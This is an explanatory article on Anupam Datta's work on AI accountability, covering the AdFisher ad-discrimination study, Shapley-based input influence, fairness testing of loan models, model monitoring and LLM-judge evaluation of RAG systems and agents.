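# Anupam Datta's views on trustworthy AI, accountability and regulation

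## Who Anupam Datta is and what he means by trustworthy AI

Anupam Datta is a computer scientist who studies how people can check automated systems for unfairness, privacy violations and errors. He taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 2007 to 2022. In 2019 he co-founded TruEra, which made software for testing AI models, and he was its president and chief scientist until the data company Snowflake bought it in 2024. His Snowflake staff profile, *Anupam Datta*, says he leads the company's AI research and teaches a Stanford University course on trustworthy AI. Since 2019 he has worked for companies that sell the kind of tools he recommends, so he has a commercial interest in their adoption.

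Most of his positions go back to his university work, which he presented as research on accountability. The abstract of *Privacy and Fairness through Accountability*, a talk he gave in those years, describes two projects. In the first, his group and Microsoft Research built a tool that checked every day whether the data analysis behind the Bing search engine complied with Microsoft's own privacy policies. The second examined Google's advertising from the outside, without Google's help, and produced the finding that set the direction of his later career.

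### The advertising study

Google's Ad Settings page used to show users what the company had inferred about them, including their gender, and let them edit it. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014; final version 2015) asked whether changing the gender entry changed the ads a person saw. Amit Datta was then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, and Michael Carl Tschantz was a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley.

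The researchers wrote a program, AdFisher, to simulate users, because any difference between the ads shown to real men and women might come from differences in how they browse. AdFisher opened 1,000 copies of Firefox with no history or cookies and randomly set the gender to male in half and female in the other half. Every browser visited the same 100 employment websites and then the Times of India news site, where AdFisher recorded the text ads that Google served. The researchers ran the browsers in batches of ten on one machine and compared each browser only with others running at the same time.

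The experiment took place in May 2014, lasted 45 hours and yielded about 43,000 ads. To test whether the two groups had received different ads, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on 900 of the browsers to guess a browser's gender setting from its ads. The model guessed correctly for 93% of the other 100 browsers, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then shuffled the male and female labels a million times and counted how often a random labelling did as well. After correcting for having run five gender experiments, they put the probability of getting such a result by chance below 1 in 20,000. This method does not assume that the ads are independent of one another, an assumption that would be hard to defend because all the browsers draw on the same advertisers' budgets.

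The two ads that best identified a male browser came from a career coaching service, the Barrett Group, and promoted executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. According to the researchers' summary page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising*, 402 of the 500 simulated men and 60 of the 500 simulated women saw the more frequent of the two ads at least once. US employment lawyers often divide one group's approval rate by that of the better-treated group to get a disparate impact ratio, and treat a value under 80% as a warning sign. If seeing the ad counts as approval, the ratio here is about 15%. Tschantz made this comparison in a later talk, but added that the researchers were not alleging illegal disparate impact, since the ad offered coaching and not a job.

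Datta and colleagues established that in one month, on one site, the gender setting caused a large difference in who saw one company's ads. They do not claim that their results apply to users in general. No difference appeared in a parallel run in which the browsers skipped the employment sites. Three repeats in July 2014, one of them on the Guardian's website, were all inconclusive, with the model's accuracy at only 55 to 57%. In the July run with the original set-up, the coaching ads were shown only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 showings went to male browsers, which continues the pattern, but there were too few to prove anything.

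Another experiment in the same paper held up better. Half of the browsers visited 100 websites about substance abuse while the others sat idle. Google then showed the first group ads for a rehabilitation centre, the most common one 2,276 times, and showed none to the second group. The Ad Settings page of the visiting browsers listed no interests. Three later variations gave the same result. The researchers suspected remarketing, in which an advertiser's ads follow people who have visited its site, because the centre's own site was among the 100. Whatever the mechanism, the page Google provided to show users their profiles left out something that affected their ads, and users could not have learned this from the page.

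### Why the study could not say who was responsible

The experimenters controlled the gender setting and observed the ads, but they could not see how Google's software, the coaching company's instructions, other advertisers' bids and the past clicks of millions of real users affected the results. Because they assigned the setting at random, they could conclude that it caused the gap, but not how.

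Several routes would have led to the same counts. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in Online Advertising*, a paper mainly about legal liability, set them out:

- Someone at Google could have programmed the system to favour men for this ad. At a conference in 2016 Anupam Datta called this highly unlikely, though he could not rule it out.
- The Barrett Group could have asked for men, or for some trait that goes with being a man. The company denied targeting by gender. It said that it looked for people over 45 with executive experience and high pay.
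- Other advertisers could have outbid the Barrett Group for women's attention, leaving it with the male users nobody else wanted. Google itself suggested something like this to a journalist.
- Google's software could have learned that men click on such ads more often, and sent more of them to men in order to earn more clicks.

The design rules out the explanation that the male browsers looked older, richer or more senior than the female ones, because all 1,000 behaved identically. If Google's system relied on a link between gender and pay, it had learned that link from real people and applied it to the simulated users.

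In the original paper, the researchers wrote that they would blame both Google and the advertiser if Google had made it easy for the advertiser to discriminate, only the advertiser if it had got round Google's safeguards, and only Google if Google had chosen to target men. They thought it more likely that "Google has lost control over its massive, automated advertising system". If so, perhaps nobody intended or noticed the outcome.

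### From finding bias to explaining it

When the university publicised the study, Datta said that oversight of such "black boxes" was "necessary to make sure they don't compromise our values" (Spice, 2015, *Questioning the Fairness of Targeting Ads Online*). He hoped that companies would run AdFisher on their own systems and that regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would use it to spot abuses.

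Six months later, Datta wanted accountability as well as detection. At the FTC's PrivacyCon research conference, he described accountability as "assignment of responsibility and then institution of corrective measures" (FTC 2016, transcript). He argued that outsiders could not do this, and he appealed to technology companies to let researchers work with people who could see inside the systems. Access alone would not have been enough, because a machine-learning model contains a mass of numbers and no stated reasons. The researchers also needed a method for working out which inputs had driven a given result.

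That method became his main subject. According to insideHPC's *Genesis of a Model Intelligence Platform*, a friendly company profile from 2021, Datta and his doctoral student Shayak Sen began working seriously on explainability in 2015. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, by Datta, Sen and Zick, then proposed a family of measures for how strongly each input influences a system's output. By 2017 he was leading a $3 million project with National Science Foundation funding, and Palepu (2017), in *Researchers Consider Ways To Add Fairness in Automated Systems*, reports that he wanted the explanations to "inform fixes to the system to avoid future violations".

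Datta and Sen spent more than a year discussing the research with people in industry before founding TruEra with Will Uppington, a technology executive. Banks and insurers were among the first customers. Datta explained the reasoning behind the company to VentureBeat, saying that "explainability is key to guard against social harms and to build higher-quality ...". He said the same methods serve both goals, which "are not in conflict".

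Later accounts of the study are less precise than the paper. insideHPC writes of "extensive gender bias in online advertising", whereas the paper reports on one advertiser's campaign in one month. VentureBeat says the researchers lacked tools to measure the bias, but AdFisher did measure it. TruEra's website says more accurately that the team lacked tools to explain what had caused the bias. Even those tools would not have solved the Google case, because they require access to the model, which Google did not share. TruEra's customers were companies examining their own models, so the move from AdFisher to TruEra was also a move from monitoring companies from outside to helping them monitor themselves.

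### Trustworthy, explainable, accountable

Datta tends to describe trustworthiness through a list of attributes. *Course Overview*, the slides that opened Datta and Mitchell's (2021) Stanford course, gives an open-ended list that includes explainability, fairness, privacy, robustness, accuracy, auditability and reproducibility. The stated aim is to teach students to assess and improve these attributes. This usage fits a definition of trustworthy AI as AI whose relevant properties, such as accuracy, fairness and robustness, somebody has checked well enough to justify relying on it. Under that definition, a model that nobody has tested does not qualify, even if it happens to be fair.

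Explainability is a narrower idea: the ability to say which inputs, or features, drove a model's output and by how much. In a credit model, income and missed payments are features. Accountability, in the sense Datta gave it at PrivacyCon, is the duty of whoever builds or uses a system to answer for its decisions and to correct them when they are wrong.

A loan application shows how a model can have some of these properties without the others. In an example from the Stanford slides, a credit model turns down an applicant called Joe, and the question is why. Suppose the lender can show that Joe's ZIP code lowered his score more than anything else. The decision is explainable, but it may still be unfair if the ZIP code mostly stands in for race and adds little information about whether people there repay their loans. Now suppose a different lender, whose model passes every fairness test, turns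 Joe down because a data supplier has mixed up his payment record with a stranger's. The lender refers him to the supplier, the supplier refers him to the firm that built the model, and the firm says its software worked as designed. The model treats groups fairly, and an explanation would identify the missed payments as the reason, but nobody takes responsibility for the mistake or corrects it.

The Google study was a case of the second sort on a larger scale, with several parties who could each blame another. An explanation helps in such cases by narrowing down where the fault lies, but it does not oblige anyone to act on it.

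### The 2021 workshop

Datta's list of attributes was one of many. In March 2021 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a two-day workshop to sort through them, sponsored by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. Datta chaired the seven-member planning committee. The National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021) explains that the committee's task was to clarify the concept of trustworthiness by exploring the attributes people associate with it, rather than starting from a given definition.

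Elham Tabassi, who opened the workshop for NIST, said the institute hoped to move from general ethical principles to specific engineering requirements and a vocabulary that different disciplines could share. She listed seven attributes: safety, security, interpretability, privacy, fairness, robustness and generalizability, meaning that a system still performs reliably on real-world data that differs from its training and test data. The first panel, which Datta moderated with the legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan, brought in people from banking, medicine and transport to discuss uses of AI. Two panels on groups of attributes followed, then one on measurement and a closing session in which the committee drew out themes. Datta's remark in that session was about testing on new data.

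The speakers disagreed about what trustworthiness is. Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research treated it as conformance to a specification, but conceded that nobody can write a full specification for a system that learns from data. Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University wanted engineers to set aside people's subjective trust and ask whether a system behaves as intended. Tad Hirsch of Northeastern University denied that trust is built into a technical object. He said trust in automated essay grading matters most when a student disputes a mark, and the question then is whether the whole arrangement, including teachers and school boards, is fair. He asked for a right of appeal. Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the related point that patients trust doctors partly because there is a system for reporting errors and malpractice.

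Hirsch and Madry were describing something close to accountability, which no test of a model can provide. Another speaker, Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania, questioned the harmony Datta had described to VentureBeat. Kearns said that making a model fairer can unavoidably make it less accurate, and that different measures of fairness can be incompatible. Better explanations may show a company where such conflicts occur, but the company still has to decide how to resolve them.

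Datta's teaching that spring kept to what engineers can measure. His course with John Mitchell had a module and a homework each for explainability, fairness, privacy and robustness. Auditability was on the opening list but had neither. The list has kept changing with the technology. By autumn 2024 the Stanford course had turned to large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. The syllabus still included explainability, privacy and fairness, along with newer concerns such as whether an answer is relevant to the question and whether the source material supports it.

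## Explaining decisions and testing them for unfairness

*Ensuring Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Datta wrote while he was president of TruEra, sets out why companies should explain their models and test them for unfairness. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research and analytics, published the article in October 2020.

Datta's argument begins with a change in how lenders assess applicants. Banks used to score them with simple linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. A credit analyst could look at the inputs and tell a customer why the bank had turned her down. Machine-learning models are too complex for an analyst to do this. Even the data scientists who build a model may not know why it works, which becomes a problem when it breaks or when a regulator asks about a result.

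Datta then argues that the people affected need those reasons. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of a missed payment can check the record and dispute it if it is wrong, or improve her finances and reapply. Developers need reasons to find the source of unequal outcomes, since counting approvals can show that a model approves fewer women than men but not why. Datta concludes that companies need explainability tools and fairness assessments, both while they build a model and after they release it. He defines a fairness assessment as an examination of whether a model consistently gives a protected group worse outcomes, why it does so, and whether the difference is justified.

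TruEra sold software for both tasks, and at one point Datta overstates what it can do. He writes that lenders must be able to prove that traits such as race and sex "did not come into play", and that they need explainability tools to do so. An explanation can show that a model ignored the field marked "sex", but other inputs may carry the same information, as Datta's own research had shown four years earlier.

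### How Quantitative Input Influence works

Datta and colleagues published that research in a 2016 paper on Quantitative Input Influence (QII), which introduces the method with the example of a moving company that uses a model to help it hire. The model's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. Men tend to lift more, and the model favours men, so a correlation cannot show which of the two inputs the model uses. To find out, an analyst replaces the gender entry of every woman with a random value and runs the model again. The number of women hired does not change, but it rises when she does the same with lifting ability. The model therefore relies on lifting ability, which the company may be able to defend in court as a business necessity.

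To generalise this, the analyst picks a quantity of interest, Q. It could be one person's chance of approval, the approval rate for women, or the gap between women and men. The influence of an input is then a simple difference:

influence of input *i* = Q(real data) − Q(data with input *i* replaced by random draws from the population)

To calculate it, the analyst needs full control of the inputs and a view of every output.

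Changing one input at a time often reveals nothing. Suppose a model approves only people who are both old and rich. Changing only the age or only the income of a young applicant on a low income does not reverse the rejection, although both matter. In a test on US census data, no single input influenced the result for more than half of 19,537 people. Datta and colleagues therefore randomise sets of inputs as well, and credit each input with the difference it makes when it is added to a set. That difference depends on what the set already contains, so they average it over every order in which the inputs could be added. This average is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide joint earnings fairly among the members of a group.

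A hypothetical lender with two inputs shows the calculation. The table gives its model's probability of approval.

| | Unmarried | Married |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| High income | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Jane has a low income and is unmarried, so her probability is 0.2. John has a high income and is married, so his is 0.7. Changing Jane's inputs to John's one at a time shows how much each contributes to the gap of 0.5. If income changes first, it adds 0.1 and marriage then adds 0.4. If marriage changes first, it adds 0.2 and income then adds 0.3. Averaged over the two orders, income accounts for 0.2 of the gap and marriage for 0.3.

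The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so the researchers estimate the average from random samples. Their 2016 prototype took between 7 and 10 seconds per report for three kinds of model and 42 minutes for a fourth. They chose the Shapley value because it is the only rule that gives equal credit to inputs with equal effects, makes the credits add up to the total, and raises an input's credit whenever its contributions grow. They concede that any choice of averaging rule "reflects some normative approach".

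The experiments used public datasets and models built for the research, not models in use by lenders or police forces. In a model that predicted income from the census data, marital status contributed more to the gap between men and women than sex did. When the researchers removed sex from the inputs of one such model, the measured disparity barely changed, from 0.286 to 0.295. Deleting every input that correlates with a protected trait would not necessarily help either. In a model that predicted arrests, drug history correlated with race, but randomising drug history widened the racial gap.

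They also wrote reports for individuals. The model put "Mr. X", a 23-year-old unmarried man from Vietnam, in the low-income class despite his capital gains of $14,344. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 are in that class, so he might have suspected that his ethnicity was the cause. His report attributed the result to his marital status, family relationship and education. The other model classed "Mr. Z", a young Black man with no history of drugs or smoking, as likely to have been arrested. Suspicion would have been justified in his case, because his race, age and gender had driven the result.

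### How the comparison changes the answer

Datta returned to the subject, with Sen and others, in Snowflake's *Machine Learning Models Require the Right Explanation Framework*. Snowflake dates the article January 2025, but it is a reissue of an older TruEra post, which TruEra had already cited in *Can your approach to machine learning explainability pass these 4 key tests?* It sets four requirements for an explanation: it should reflect how much an input can change the outcome, capture causes rather than mere correlations, answer many different questions, and be accurate.

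Datta and his co-authors use US presidential elections to show why an explanation must address the right question. California supplies many of a winning Democrat's Electoral College votes, so it explains much of the vote total but little of the victory, which depends on swing states such as Pennsylvania. A lender likewise has to choose between explaining an applicant's score and explaining the decision.

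The comparison group matters just as much. "Why was Jane denied a loan?" can mean compared with everyone the bank accepted, with John, or with other women. In the hypothetical model above, income explains two fifths of the gap between Jane and John. But it explains all of the gap between Jane and Ann, who is unmarried and has a high income, while marriage explains all of the gap between Jane and Mary, who is married and has a low income. Each answer is arithmetically correct, so whoever picks the comparison has some influence over the reason given. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing marriage could compare Jane with Ann. The article warns that a bad choice produces bad explanations, but it leaves the right choice to depend on the use case.

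### A loan model under test

The INFORMS article applies fairness assessments to a bank's model for personal loans, in three steps that Datta calls measure, understand and act. He gives no approval rates, so the ones here are hypothetical. Suppose the model approves 80% of married applicants and 40% of unmarried ones, regardless of sex. Suppose also that 70% of the male applicants and 30% of the female applicants are married.

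- Men: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% approved
- Women: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52% approved

The disparate impact ratio is 52/68, or 0.76. That is under 80%, so Datta would have the data science team investigate.

Lenders are already familiar with this kind of measurement. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on 35 interviews, reports that US financial institutions have run algorithmic fairness programmes for decades and have a baseline of anti-discrimination practices that other fields largely lack. But the ratio of approval rates can mislead. If a bank approves 2% of men and 1% of women, the ratio is an alarming 0.5, while the difference is only one percentage point. Datta and colleagues measured differences in 2016 because the ratio is unstable at low approval rates.

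Pooling results across jobs can also hide a disparity. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a May 2026 summary by the researchers, describes 4 million job applications that one vendor's tool screened for 150 employers. The tool passed the 80% test across all jobs combined, but 26% of Black applicants had applied for a position where it failed the test for their group. The underlying paper, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), argues for testing each position separately. A bank that offers several kinds of loan has the same reason to test each kind separately.

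The team can use QII to understand the gap. If equal numbers of men and women apply, half of all applicants are married. When the team assigns marital status at random, the model approves 60% of each sex and the 16-point gap vanishes, so marital status accounts for all of it. Datta's team reaches a similar finding in his example, but he adds in a footnote that US lenders may not use marital status directly.

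The remedy is the weak part. Datta's team concludes that the training data did not represent the real population, balances the proportions of married men and women in it, and retrains the model. This makes sense if the diagnosis is right. Suppose men and women who apply are equally likely to be married, but the training data contained few married women. Being married would then be partly a proxy for being a man, and the model may have given marriage weight that belonged to other traits that set those men apart. Balancing the data would correct this.

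Now suppose the data were accurate, and 70% of male and 30% of female applicants really are married. The bank balances its data anyway, so that 50% of each sex is married. If married people in the data still repay more often, the new model may still approve 80% of married applicants and 40% of unmarried ones. On the balanced data it approves 60% of each sex, a perfect ratio of 1. But the real applicants have not changed, so the bank still approves 68% of the men and 52% of the women, and the gap has disappeared only from its own test.

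Such a bank would have to make the model rely less on marital status, or defend the gap. A surprisingly small change would satisfy the 80% threshold. If the model approved 76% of married and 44% of unmarried applicants, the approval rates for men and women would be 66.4% and 53.6%, a ratio of 0.81 with a gap of almost 13 points. Rebalancing fails here, but Datta presents it as one remedy among many, so his procedure still works as long as the team studies who is applying as closely as it studies the model.

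### Should lenders use simpler models?

At the 2021 workshop that Datta chaired, Agus Sudjianto of the bank Wells Fargo agreed that finding the source of a harm requires explainability, according to the National Academies. But he argued that for decisions as important as credit approval, lenders should use models that people can understand directly, rather than rely on tools that explain a complex model afterwards. Lenders that did so would have much less need for QII and products built on it.

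Datta and colleagues had anticipated this in 2016. They described their approach as "forensic", since it explains a model after training and leaves developers free to use any kind. They wrote that restricting developers to interpretable models raises a concern about lost accuracy. The dispute therefore depends on how much accuracy a lender would lose, which neither side quantified. Where the loss is small, Sudjianto has the better case, because an interpretable model gives a rejected applicant the actual rule, while QII gives her a summary that depends on a choice of comparison and averaging method.

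A readable model can still be unfair. The hypothetical loan model uses one input and anyone could understand it, but it fails the 80% test. Sudjianto's proposal would replace Datta's explanation tools in some cases, but not his fairness assessments.

### When explanations mislead

Recent research supports Sudjianto's side. Most of it concerns SHAP, a widely used method that also relies on Shapley values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that SHAP can give a score of zero to an input that matters and a nonzero score to one that does not.

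For example, suppose a bank scores applicants on whether they already have an account and whether they have savings. Everyone with an account scores 0.4, regardless of savings. People without an account score 0.5 if they have savings and 0.1 if they do not. Half of all applicants have an account and half have savings, independently of each other. For an applicant who has both, the Shapley calculation gives savings a credit of 0.05 and the account a credit of zero. Yet savings make no difference to her score while she has the account, and without the account she would score 0.5 instead of 0.4. The account gets no credit because its effects cancel out in the average. It helps her compared with the typical applicant but hurts her compared with other savers. QII, which averages over random replacements, gives the same misleading result here.

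*The Explanation Game* (2025) reports experiments showing that the problem also occurs in practice, and traces it to the quantity that SHAP averages, not to Shapley values as such. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, also stresses how strongly the choice of that quantity affects the result. Datta's warning that explanation frameworks are easy to get wrong is compatible with these findings. But a company can follow his advice, choose a sensible question and comparison group, and still get a score of zero for the input that decided the case.

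Even a sound attribution may be poor advice. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), a score equals one input minus the square of a second, and an applicant has values of 16 and 4. Raising the second input always lowers her score. If other people's values for it are spread evenly between 2 and 5, its Shapley value is −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, it is +12, because she now compares well with the others, even though neither she nor the model has changed. This weakens Datta's claim that reasons help people get a better outcome next time, because an applicant needs to know what would happen if she changed something, and the attribution only shows what set her apart from others.

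Bad explanations can be worse than none if they make people trust a faulty model. In *Beyond Explainability*, the legal scholars Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) cite research on this effect and argue that regulators should put more weight on validation, meaning tests of whether a system's outputs are reliable and consistent. They say a validated medical tool can be trustworthy even if nobody can explain it. They still want explanations where providing them isn't too burdensome. In their example, a flawed credit model penalises some groups, and because nobody can explain it, the people affected cannot identify or challenge the source of the bias. Datta makes the same point about objecting to decisions. His case for explanations is stronger for developers than for rejected applicants, because developers can check an explanation by changing the input and rerunning the model, while applicants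 usually have to trust the lender.

### Conflicting measures of fairness

At the 2021 workshop, Michael Kearns raised the conflict between fairness measures, which a lender faces even if it knows exactly why its model approves fewer women. He also called equal approval rates a blunt instrument because they guarantee nothing to any individual, and said that making a model fairer to one subgroup can make it less fair to another.

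The loan figures can illustrate the conflict. If 68 of every 100 men and 52 of every 100 women who apply would repay, a perfect model would approve exactly those people. It would make no mistakes about either sex, but the disparate impact ratio would still be 0.76. To equalise approval rates, the bank would have to reject men who would repay, approve women who would not, or both. Whether the model needs changing depends on whether fairness means equal error rates, which it already has, or equal access to credit.

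Datta's definition of a fairness assessment allows for this, since it includes judging whether a disparity is justified. His method does not make that judgment, and he and his colleagues never said it did. They called QII "a diagnostic tool" and offered no definition of fairness. In their example, universities can learn how much test scores affect admissions and still disagree about whether to use them. Some information does help settle such disputes. For example, a bank cannot defend its use of marital status without knowing that it uses this factor, and how much.

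### Are people more biased than machines?

By November 2022 Datta was making a more optimistic argument. "People are often more biased than machines", he wrote in KDnuggets' *What To Expect for AI Quality Trends In 2023*, predicting wider recognition that AI could reduce bias. He cited no study. Two studies from March 2026 compared people with machines in recruitment, with opposite results.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real technology jobs in the United States and had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same interviews. Shortlists based on the AI scores contained over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more applicants from under-represented minorities. The AI scores were also at least twice as good at predicting applicants' career success a year later, which matters because higher scores for women do not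 by themselves prove less bias. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and an applicant's first answer influenced how they judged later ones.

The same experiment shows why testing only the scoring model is too narrow. The AI tool scored recorded interviews, in which applicants answer questions on a platform with no interviewer present. Asking applicants for a recorded interview cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 points for a live online interview. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, and some women whom the tool would have rated highly left before it could score them.

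Kaya and Bogers (2026) found the reverse in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of Jobindex, the Danish job portal where Kaya works. They examined 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and divided women's chance of selection by men's. The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters searched on their own and 0.699 for the top candidates on the AI system's list. It was highest, at 0.854, when recruiters looked at the AI list and then searched for more people. The researchers suspect that the system had learned from years when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

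Recruiters at Jobindex chose when to consult the list, often according to the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy, so differences between jobs may explain part of the benefit of combining the two. The ratio also covers everyone with a CV online, qualified or not. The American experiment is a better test of Datta's claim because people and machine judged the same interviews, but it tested one product on three kinds of job. His "often" is defensible if it isn't taken to mean "usually". A company that wants to rely on his claim would have to compare its own model with its own staff, and matching them might not be enough. Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research told the 2021 workshop that people generally expect machines to do better than humans before they accept them as fair.

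## Testing AI systems before and after release

Datta holds that testing a model once is not enough, because real-world data can change and make the model less reliable than it was when tested. This change is called drift. A lender that explains its model and tests it for unfairness learns how the model behaves only on the data it has at the time. Datta therefore argues for continuous evaluation, which means testing a system during development and repeatedly while it is in use.

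If a lender starts to receive applications from people unlike those in its model's training data, it can detect this drift at once by comparing new applications with old ones. But applicants may also look the same as before and repay less often, perhaps because interest rates have risen. The lender can't detect that change from the applications, so it has to wait for missed payments, and meanwhile it makes more bad loans.

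Datta gave two further reasons in his 2022 KDnuggets article. The data scientists who build a model often test it themselves, by hand, which can leave blind spots. He also compared AI with business software, whose use "really took off" only once testing and monitoring had become common. He thought AI had reached the same point, with monitoring still "nascent and ad hoc".

The claim about blind spots has some independent support. At the 2021 workshop, according to the National Academies, Nico Economou of the company H5 discussed NIST's tests of software that searches legal documents for evidence. Its operators typically thought it more accurate than NIST found it to be. The comparison with business software is weaker. Datta, who was selling testing tools, cites no evidence that testing came before wide use, and wide use may equally have created the demand for testing. But it helps his case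 that a model can become less accurate just because people's behaviour has changed, while an ordinary program keeps working as it did until somebody changes it or the systems around it.

In the workshop's closing session, Datta noted that several speakers had called for tests of how well a system copes with the wider world. The published summary follows this with an argument for continuous assessment, so that developers quickly notice when performance is degrading, but it is unclear whether Datta made that argument himself.

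Katherine Heller of Duke University and Google had told the workshop that developers typically use pictures of patients who have had surgery to train models to recognise serious skin lesions, and the models come to rely on the surgical scars. Such a model could do well on test pictures from the same source and badly on patients who still need the operation. The model was unreliable from the first day, so this is not drift. Either monitoring after release or a better test before it would catch the problem.

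### What went wrong at Zillow

Datta's example of poor testing was Zillow, a US property website that also bought and resold homes. In November 2021 it announced that it would close that business, Zillow Offers. A year later Datta said "outdated models" had led the company to buy too many homes at inflated prices, and he predicted more failures of this kind.

In its quarterly results, Zillow Group (2021) confirmed that it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for, and wrote down their value by about $304 million. But its chief executive, Rich Barton, gave a different reason for closing the home-buying business. He said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" and that expanding the business would make the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled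 home buying business* also cites the amount of money the business tied up. Zillow did not mention outdated or poorly tested models in its announcement.

The two diagnoses differ in how much monitoring could have helped. Suppose a company offers $305,000 for a house worth $300,000 because prices have been rising 1.5% a month and its model predicts that the house will sell for about $318,000 in four months. If prices stop rising, the company loses $5,000 before costs. An outdated model would keep producing such offers long after prices had levelled off, and monitoring would catch the error. But if prices levelled off without warning the day after the purchase, an up-to-date model would have produced the same offer. Monitoring could then have alerted the company to stop buying, but could not have prevented the first losses.

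The public figures are not enough to determine which diagnosis is right, and each side had a reason to prefer its own. Judging by them, though, monitoring would probably have worked slowly. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so it could learn little from sale prices about its most recent offers. The losses also continued after Zillow knew about the problem. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy, and it still had to complete purchases already under contract.

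### From predictions to generated text

Datta extended the argument to large language models in a video interview while still at TruEra. He said that their failures are harder to trace than ordinary software bugs because many come from the training data rather than the code. When one of his co-founders asked ChatGPT who had founded TruEra, it named Datta correctly but made up the other two founders and a 2019 purchase of the company by the software firm SAP. Datta expected businesses to run into such errors often because they ask about specific things, such as how to fix a fault on one customer's network.

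Datta wanted developers to run a set of tests suited to their application, fix what fails before release, and keep monitoring afterwards. Some tests are simple. For example, chatbots sometimes answer in English when asked a question in another language. A small model can detect this, and an extra instruction can correct it. He also wanted applications to look facts up in a trusted collection of documents, so people can trace an answer to its source.

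The interviewer asked whether developers were building these applications too quickly. Datta agreed that they needed to test more but did not propose slowing down. He welcomed their ability to build in days or weeks what used to take six months. He said that chatbots were already in heavy use while the tools for monitoring them were still at an early stage. This is hard to reconcile with his comparison with business software, in which routine testing comes before wide use.

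### Three checks on an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages that bear on a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. In 2023 TruEra's team introduced the RAG triad, a set of three checks for such systems:

- Context relevance: do the retrieved passages bear on the question?
- Groundedness: do the passages support each claim in the answer?
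- Answer relevance: does the answer address the question?

An LLM judge, a language model that scores another AI system's output, carries out each check and gives a mark from 0 to 3. It does not need a list of correct answers, which companies often lack.

Suppose an employee asks how many weeks of parental leave her company offers. The system retrieves the leave policy, which gives 16 weeks, but answers "20 weeks". The retrieved passage is relevant and the answer addresses the question, so the system passes two checks. It fails on groundedness because the policy doesn't support the figure of 20. The developer now knows that the search worked and the error arose when the model wrote the answer.

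Now suppose the system answers "16 weeks", but the policy it retrieved is out of date and the company has cut the leave to 12. The answer passes all three checks but is wrong. Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* (2025) warns that an incorrect answer can score as perfectly relevant. The scoring instructions also give an honest "I don't know" full marks for groundedness but zero for answer relevance. A developer who tuned a system to raise answer relevance alone would therefore discourage it from giving that answer.

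### How often the judges are wrong

Snowflake published its tests of the three judges in January 2025. The judges ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the labels in public datasets.

| Check | Share of the judge's approvals that were correct | Share of good items that the judge approved |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | 51% | 87% |
| Groundedness | 78% | 85% |
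| Answer relevance | 99% | 66% |

The source did not support 22% of the claims that the groundedness judge approved. Nearly half of the passages that the context judge approved were irrelevant. The answer judge almost never approved a bad answer, but its test was easy because the researchers had made the bad ones by swapping answers between unrelated questions. It still rejected a third of the good answers.

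These judges matched or beat rival tools on most measures, and newer language models may do better than GPT-4o. Errors of this size matter more when a company relies on a judge to decide whether one answer is safe to send to a customer than when a developer compares two versions of a system and the judge makes the same mistakes about both.

### Scoring an agent's plan and actions

An agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of steps, often using software tools, to reach a goal. It can make mistakes long before it writes an answer, or reach the right answer inefficiently. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Datta co-authored, extends the use of LLM judges to the whole process. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Separate judges assess whether the plan suits the goal, whether the agent chose the right tools and used them properly, whether it followed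 its plan, whether its steps were logically consistent, and whether it wasted effort.

Snowflake's plain-language account *What's Your Agent's GPA?* (November 2025) gives the example of an agent that skipped several steps of its plan and gave an incomplete answer. Checking the answer alone would have revealed the gap, but the agent's low score for following its plan showed the developer where the gap came from.

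The researchers tested the judges on TRAIL/GAIA, a set of 117 logs from an agent that searches the web to answer difficult questions. Experts had marked 570 errors in these logs. The team used about half of the logs to develop the judges and the rest, with 281 errors, to test them. The baseline was a single LLM judge that looked for every kind of error at once. It did better when given a description of how the agent worked, and the table shows those results.

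| | Errors found | Errors traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 154 of 281 (55%) | 138 of 281 (49%) |
| Six GPA judges | 267 of 281 (95%) | 241 of 281 (86%) |

Jia and colleagues credit the improvement to specialisation. Some of it may come from using six judges, which gives six chances to catch each error. The results also depend on whether people or a language model marks the judges' output. When three people decided whether the output had identified each error, they found that the judge for tool use caught 97% of the errors in its category. When a language model did the marking, the figure was 79%.

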